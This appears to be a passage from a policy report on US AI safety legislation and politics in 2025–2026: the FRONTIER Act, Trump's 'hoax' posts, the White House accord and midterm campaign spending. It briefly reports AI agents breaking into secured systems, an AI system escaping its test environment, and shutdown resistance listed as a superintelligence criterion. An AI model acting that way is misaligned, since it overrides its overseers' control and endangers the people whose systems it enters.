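Republicans and Democrats have jointly sponsored bills that would let officials intervene in an emergency, and one that would make testing a condition of deployment. The testing bill, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that deployed a model without taking part in the Energy Department's testing programme would be fined at least $1 million a day. Hawley, a conservative Republican, is therefore sponsoring something close to licensing, which most supporters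 of moderate rules avoid.

However, sponsorship is weaker evidence than a vote, because a senator can introduce a bill alone, knowing that party leaders will never bring it to the floor. Hawley's sponsorship shows that a Republican can hold this view, but not that many do.

The ban that Sanders and Casar propose has the least cross-party support of the four, at least among its leading sponsors. Its definition of superintelligence could also cause trouble. Crowell & Moring lists several of the criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems in July. The ban might cover existing models if meeting one criterion were enough, but it would cover far fewer models if all the criteria were required. People who support banning a hypothetical machine may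 not support withdrawing a product already on sale.

### Liability and the wider harms

The FRONTIER Act wouldn't create a right for victims to sue developers, though its preemption clause wouldn't override states' general injury laws. Under the Act, victims could sue the outside assessors only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade qualified organisations to carry out assessments, but it would also remove one reason to be careful.

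Other legislators would rather rely on lawsuits. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would let people sue the operators and developers of AI agents over hacking. Trahan has a separate bill on the same subject, the CLAIM Act. Liability has supporters in both parties, but they have kept it out of the main frontier safety bill. Adding it might lose the bill some support from Republicans who see lawsuits as a burden on innovation and from companies that would accept audits but not liability.

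Congress agrees much more easily on AI harms outside frontier safety. In April 2025 the House voted 409 to 2 for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove sexual images published without a person's consent, including AI-generated ones. It was the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August. The victims are easy to identify, and the law gives platforms a specific duty. Frontier safety bills deal with harm that mostly hasn't happened yet, so their sponsors have to persuade colleagues that the danger is real before they can argue about the remedy.

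The attack on Hugging Face may have made that a little easier. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, cited an AI system's escape from its test environment as a reason for the bill. In November, House members from both parties also formed the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its leaders are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write AI bills and act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus started with more than two dozen of the House's 435 members, and joining it doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule.

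### What was still undecided in December 2026

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December, but Trahan was still rewriting the bill at the start of December. The AI measures closest to passing were the chip restrictions in the defence bill, not safety rules.

Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, so they could pass a version with floor preemption through the House without Republican help. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, more than Democrats will have. Trump would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. A roll-call vote on that version would show how many Republicans accept a federal safety duty without a single national standard.

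## How AI safety became a party question in the United States

The FRONTIER Act began as the work of two House members. Leaders of both parties showed little interest in their early efforts, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). That changed on one Monday in September 2026, when the Republican president called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax and the Democratic leaders in the House and Senate demanded urgent action. By November, candidates were campaigning on AI, and rival political groups had spent tens of millions of dollars on their races.

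### How specialist questions turn partisan

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained why policy on technical subjects often stays much the same for years and then changes quickly. Most of the time, a few specialists control policy on a subject, usually members of one or two committees, agency officials and the companies they deal with. They lose control when an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the subject draws in presidents, party leaders and voters, and large changes then become possible.

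Nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s one congressional committee and the Atomic Energy Commission ran nuclear policy, and newspapers mostly treated reactors as progress. Critics later persuaded many people that reactors were dangerous, and took their complaints to courts, state governments and other committees. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977.

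An issue can attract public attention without dividing the parties. Car safety attracted enormous attention in 1966, and Congress passed the new law with no votes against it. Parties usually divide when their leaders take opposite sides. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people who follow politics closely tend to agree when party leaders agree and to move apart when the leaders disagree. Barber and Pope's experiment with Trump's endorsements found that many Republicans follow his position whether it is liberal or conservative. Once voters have moved, fewer politicians break with their party because doing so risks losing a primary.

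### The comparison with climate policy

In one of six posts on 14 September, Trump wrote that the fear of an AI takeover was even wilder than "the Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

Climate policy once had support in both parties. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to act on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. Two years later, Congress passed his bill on acid rain and other air pollution by 401 votes to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. As late as 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, wanted a legal limit on greenhouse gas emissions. But only eight House Republicans voted for such a limit in 2009, and no Republican in Congress voted for the large climate law of 2022.

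Voters also split by party over climate change. In 1997 Gallup found that 52 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 76 and 42 per cent, and the gap had grown from 4 points to 34. Between those polls, the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting emissions, and President George W. Bush rejected it. Pew asked a different question in 2022 and found that 78 per cent of Democrats and 23 per cent of Republicans considered climate change a major threat.

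In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back much of the 2022 climate law's support for clean energy. It did so in the tax and spending bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

The parties are still much closer on AI than on climate, but opinion on AI appears to have shifted faster. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI was 14 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2021, but 7 points higher among Democrats by 2026. That is a shift of 21 points in five years, whereas the climate gap took 11 years to grow by 30 points. The two questions are very different, which limits the comparison.

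AI might still avoid the same outcome as climate policy, because its industry is less united. Most oil and coal companies opposed limits on emissions, while AI companies and their executives fund campaigns on both sides. Frontier developers also employ most of their staff in places like San Francisco, so few Republican legislators have local jobs to protect by opposing safety rules.

### Biden's order, its repeal and Vance's Paris speech

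President Biden's executive order of October 2023 connected AI safety with the Democratic Party more clearly than before. The Center for AI Safety noted at the time that the order addressed catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report the training to the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order also dealt with discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

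Dean Ball's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, published in Hyperdimensional just after the 2024 election, argued that the Biden administration had turned Republicans against AI safety by trying to advance all its cultural and political priorities through every policy. Ball, who later worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that Republicans had therefore come to see even research on catastrophic risks as a progressive cause. The party's 2024 platform gives him some support, because it promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI partly for imposing "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on the technology.

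In 2026 the White House also opposed Utah's HB 286, a much narrower bill written by a Republican, so breadth can't be the whole explanation.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. He didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. When Trump chose Vance as his running mate in 2024, the AI Safety Newsletter reported that Vance had already accused big technology companies of overstating AI's risks to justify rules that would stifle competition.

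In June 2025 the administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety" but keeping some of the institute's work. CAISI tested Kimi K3 a year later.

### The week of 14 September 2026

Trump's first response to Amodei's call for slower development was fairly mild. On Sunday 13 September he told reporters that "we can put guardrails" and said he wasn't downplaying the risks, though he also complained about negative voices, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

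Trump was much more hostile the next day, when he posted about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called opponents traitors, and claimed that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. David Sacks had already blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials.

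These posts are the kind of cue Zaller described. A Republican voter who has never thought about testing AI models can infer from the posts that worrying about the models is something Democrats do.

Speaker Johnson offered a narrower interpretation the following day. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes him as saying that the hoax was the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. A person can reject that claim and still want developers to test their models. Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Johnson also said on television that he would recall the House for a vote on AI regulation "if we had the solution".

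Democratic leaders wanted faster action. Chuck Schumer, who leads the party in the Senate, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on frontier testing, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. "If Trump does not act, Congress must," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Hakeem Jeffries promised to make AI a priority, and a group of House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

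They didn't agree on what to pass. Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee with subpoena power, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models. Many Democrats also had reason to wait because they expected to control at least one house of Congress in January.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after his posts, Trump signed a one-page safety agreement with six technology executives. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four commitments:

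- controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the process

The accord's commitment to outside auditors goes further than the safety laws of California and New York, which don't require them. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company could keep its promise even if it hired a friendly auditor and set its own test. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, responded that Trump was not serious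 about AI's risks.

Biden had also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in the summer of 2023, so the two presidents' approaches have more in common than their speeches suggest. The main difference is that Biden later added a legal duty to report, which Trump had revoked and not replaced.

The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Supporters of a federal law can now quote a document Trump signed, which may make it easier for a Republican to vote for audits. The accord may also give Republicans a reason to say no law is needed.

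### Dissenters in both parties

Several prominent Republicans disagreed with Trump. In the Senate, Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk" and sponsoring the testing bill with Richard Blumenthal. Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session of Congress on AI. Steve Bannon, like Sanders, wanted urgent laws to slow the technology down. The day after Trump's posts, even Vance said that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop on their own, according to the Hindustan Times.

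John Thune may be the most important dissenter because, as Senate Republican leader, he helps decide which bills get a vote. He and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. The Hindustan Times reports that the bill might also let the government ask a court to block a model's release. The two senators hadn't published a text by mid-September, so Thune could still abandon the effort without voting against anything.

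Both candidates in Michigan's Senate race wanted slower AI development, so AI safety briefly looked like a valence issue, with both sides promising the same result. The Republican, Mike Rogers, a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, called for a pause on frontier research. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, still spent about $1 million supporting Rogers, who lost.

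Some Democrats are friendly to the industry too. On the same Monday as Trump's posts, Barack Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, which aims to rebuild the party's relationship with the technology industry and promote what Harris called "sensible" oversight. Its funder, the venture capitalist Ron Conway, had also given money to Leading the Future, the network that opposes state AI rules. At the same time, Obama was urging Democrats to take AI's dangers seriously. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported, stressed the need to protect American innovation and competitiveness.

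Because of these dissenters, AI is much less partisan than climate is now. But in September the clearest dissent came from politicians who did not have to vote, and dissent had not yet produced a federal safety law.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. Gage reports from federal records that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

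Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the rival Public First network. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections and that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The condition restricts Anthropic's own donation, but the donation can still free the nonprofit to spend other donors' money on campaigns.

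Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, object mainly to the power of AI companies. They raised money from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and set out to make the industry's support a liability for candidates who received it.

Published totals for all this spending differ by more than $100 million because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
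|---|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future announced it had available, not money it spent | NDTV Profit |
| $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future, plus more than $63 million by Public First on its own count | NDTV Profit |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against federal candidates by all AI-focused super PACs, from federal records up to 6 November | Gage |
| $50.7 million | Spending by the two main networks in the primaries only | Sledge |
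| $250 million | Spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |

The $72.3 million figure is the most comparable across groups because it applies the same definition to all of them. It covers "independent expenditures", meaning money that a group spends, without coordinating with a campaign, to urge people to vote for or against a named candidate. It leaves out general advertising about AI, running costs such as staff, and spending on races for state office, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Florida's election for governor. These omissions, and spending that groups hadn't yet reported, probably explain much of the gap between $72.3 million and $117 million.

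*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of its $250 million total to the cryptocurrency industry. That leaves roughly $80 million for AI, which is reasonably close to Gage's total.

By both available counts, groups that wanted more regulation outspent groups that wanted less. Gage reports $44.4 million against $27.9 million, and NDTV Profit reports $63 million for Public First against $54 million for Leading the Future. These figures don't fit the usual picture of industry money overwhelming supporters of safety rules, although Public First's side also has a lot of industry money.

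The largest technology donors also gave far more outside these networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put Andreessen and Horowitz's political donations at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. He had agreed with Amodei's call for slower development, but his money can't be counted as AI safety spending because about half of it supported Texas Republicans on many issues.

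### The Bores primary

About $21 million of the $50.7 million that Sledge counted in the primaries went into a single race. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. (Those rounded figures add up to $23 million, slightly more than Sledge found in federal records.)

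The side supporting Bores spent almost twice as much as the side opposing him, which Miller and colleagues leave out when they write that Big Tech's money buried him. His defeat therefore isn't good evidence that money from AI's investors can defeat anyone who regulates them. It also doesn't show that Democratic voters rejected AI safety, because the candidates differed in many other ways.

The attacks may have helped Bores at first. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety rules, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin is an ally of Bores and has an interest in saying so, and little-known candidates often gain support during a campaign.

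The race had a clearer effect on the donors. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI's employees strongly objected, and Conway said in October that he wouldn't donate again. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

### Win rates in safe and competitive seats

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom had won their seats when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First's record was 10 out of 17. Leading the Future's advantage looks smaller when one considers which races it chose.

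According to White, cryptocurrency's main super PAC, Fairshake, backed mostly favourites so that it could advertise a win rate of about 92 per cent. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that supports 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 who have an even chance can expect 44 victories, a similar rate, without changing any votes.

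Leading the Future did worse in competitive general elections. According to Gage, it entered three and lost all of them. Its most expensive defeat was in South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Reports of its spending for her range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in the press. The network did better with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat in a close race, but it had spent its money supporting him in the primary.

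Gage lists nine general-election candidates backed by Public First. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. In Moskowitz's district, Public First backed his Republican opponent even though it wanted stricter rules, while its rival network had backed Moskowitz, a Democrat.

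Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together claimed the best record, with all 11 candidates they opposed losing. That count includes Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Of the ten different candidates, nine were Republicans running in a very bad year for their party.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee influence over the candidate's positions. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

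### The exit polls and the data-centre votes

In the NBC News exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23 per cent of voters in that poll called data centres "crucial" to their choice for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. Three-quarters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

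People could give the same answer about several issues, so those answers don't mean that AI decided 56 per cent of votes. Nearly nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor, according to Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026).

There were also direct votes on data centres. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, almost half of them in Ohio, and the industry lost 40. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. (NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions, so the exact number depends on what one includes.)

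The data-centre votes are poor evidence of voters' views on frontier AI safety, because people can oppose a local data centre without having an opinion about testing models for biological weapons risks. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on local data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the companies behind it.

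The votes are more useful as evidence about the parties. Opposition to data centres doesn't divide neatly by party. In the same survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed building them in their communities. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republican voters opposed having a new one in their area, but that they still voted mostly for Republicans.

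### Why AI's effect on the result is hard to isolate

Democrats won both houses of Congress, gaining more than 40 seats in the House. Voters blamed Trump for high prices, and three-quarters were dissatisfied or angry about the country's direction. Many Republicans would have lost regardless of what they said about AI.

All ten candidates targeted by the groups that campaigned against AI money lost, but this is weak evidence that the campaigns worked. Nine were Republicans, and the groups had probably chosen vulnerable ones. If each already had an 80 per cent chance of losing, all nine would lose about 13 per cent of the time even if the races were unrelated. The true chance would be higher because the same national mood affected every race. A swing towards the Democrats can't explain the defeat of the tenth candidate, the Californian Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but one race is too few to show much.

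A candidate's position on AI may not have mattered as much as Democrats claim. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and the Republican Senate candidate, Ken Paxton, turned against data centres as public opposition grew, and both still lost. Voters may not have believed them or may have cared more about something else.

In the August survey, people who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate to the Republican by 48 per cent to 25. Opposition to data centres was still linked to voting preference after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is some evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but the survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. People who already planned to vote Democratic may have turned against data centres because their candidates did.

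A better test would compare similar districts with and without a proposed data centre. If Democrats gained 12 points in districts with one and 10 points in those without, the local dispute might account for about 2 points. The comparison would still miss any effect that AI had on voters everywhere.

### How safety advocates disagree about strategy

Some supporters of safety rules want above all to keep the issue bipartisan, because one party's opposition could block new laws for years and lead to the repeal of old ones. Public First has separate arms for each party for this reason. Carson told the Hindustan Times that supporters may need to compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover liability and children's use of chatbots as well as existential risks.

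The midterms set this strategy back, since most of Public First's Republicans lost. But so many other Republicans lost that these defeats are weak evidence about whether Republicans can support safety rules. A more serious difficulty is that advocates can't keep an issue bipartisan by themselves. Carson also predicted that every Democratic presidential candidate in 2028 would support "a pause of some kind". If the Republican candidates then campaigned against a pause, voters would get the opposing cues that bipartisan advocates want to avoid.

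The policy writer Anton Leicht proposed a truce between safety advocates and the "tech right", the investors and officials around Sacks. Safety advocates would accept federal preemption in return for frontier safety rules. Before the midterms, Leicht argued that the tech right was weaker than it looked, since it offered Trump expertise and money but few voters, and that its influence depended on the public not caring much about AI. He expected Leading the Future to have trouble copying Fairshake, because voters care far more about AI than about cryptocurrency, and politicians could gain support by attacking the AI industry. The midterm results supported that prediction.

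He also warned safety advocates against hoping for the tech right's collapse. He expected populists to replace it, and he thought they would understand the technology less and pursue policies aimed at protecting jobs. As long as both groups compete for influence among Republicans, outsiders can work with one against the other.

A truce is hard to arrange because Sacks can't promise Trump's signature or Republican votes, and safety advocates can't promise that state legislators will stop writing laws. The tech right's poor results also gave advocates less reason to offer concessions. Someone who agreed with Leicht's analysis before the election could reasonably conclude afterwards that advocates should concede less.

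The third strategy is to make safety a Democratic cause and wait until the party has the votes to pass laws. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together come closest to this position. The strategy has worked in states that Democrats control, and the party will have majorities in both houses of Congress from January 2027. But a federal bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, so a strong law is unlikely before a new president takes office in January 2029. Democrats passed the 2022 climate law without Republicans by using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, but Senate rules would probably not allow that procedure for a requirement to test models.

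The repeal of much of that climate law shows the risk of passing legislation on party lines, but some party-line laws last. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010 without any Republican votes, and the law survived in 2017, when Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses. By then, repeal could have cost millions of people their health insurance. An AI safety law would have no comparable group of beneficiaries, because nobody can tell whether the law protected them from an accident.

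The risk of waiting for a better AI bill depends on how soon the danger arrives. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim supported accepting the Great American AI Act, the draft that the FRONTIER Act came from. He argued that it would start building the federal institutions that AI governance needs, and that hoping for a better bill from a Democratic Congress could waste time. He also doubted that advocates would get to make that choice, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the election and Republican leaders were sceptical too.

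Whether to pass a modest law now or wait for a stronger one depends partly on how likely the stronger law is and when the danger comes. Suppose a modest law could start in 2027 and cut the yearly risk of a disaster by 20 per cent, while a strong law could start in 2029 and cut it by 60 per cent. If the yearly risk without either law is constant from 2027 to 2036, the modest law removes the equivalent of two years of risk and the strong one removes 4.8. Waiting is then better only if the chance of getting the strong law is above about 42 per cent. If more than two-thirds of the danger comes before 2029, the modest law is better even if waiting would guarantee the strong one.

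The example assumes that advocates can have only one of the two laws. A modest law with floor preemption would let states go further and let Congress strengthen it later, so advocates would give up little by accepting it. They would give up much more by accepting a law that permanently displaced stricter state laws, especially if Congress lost interest after passing it.
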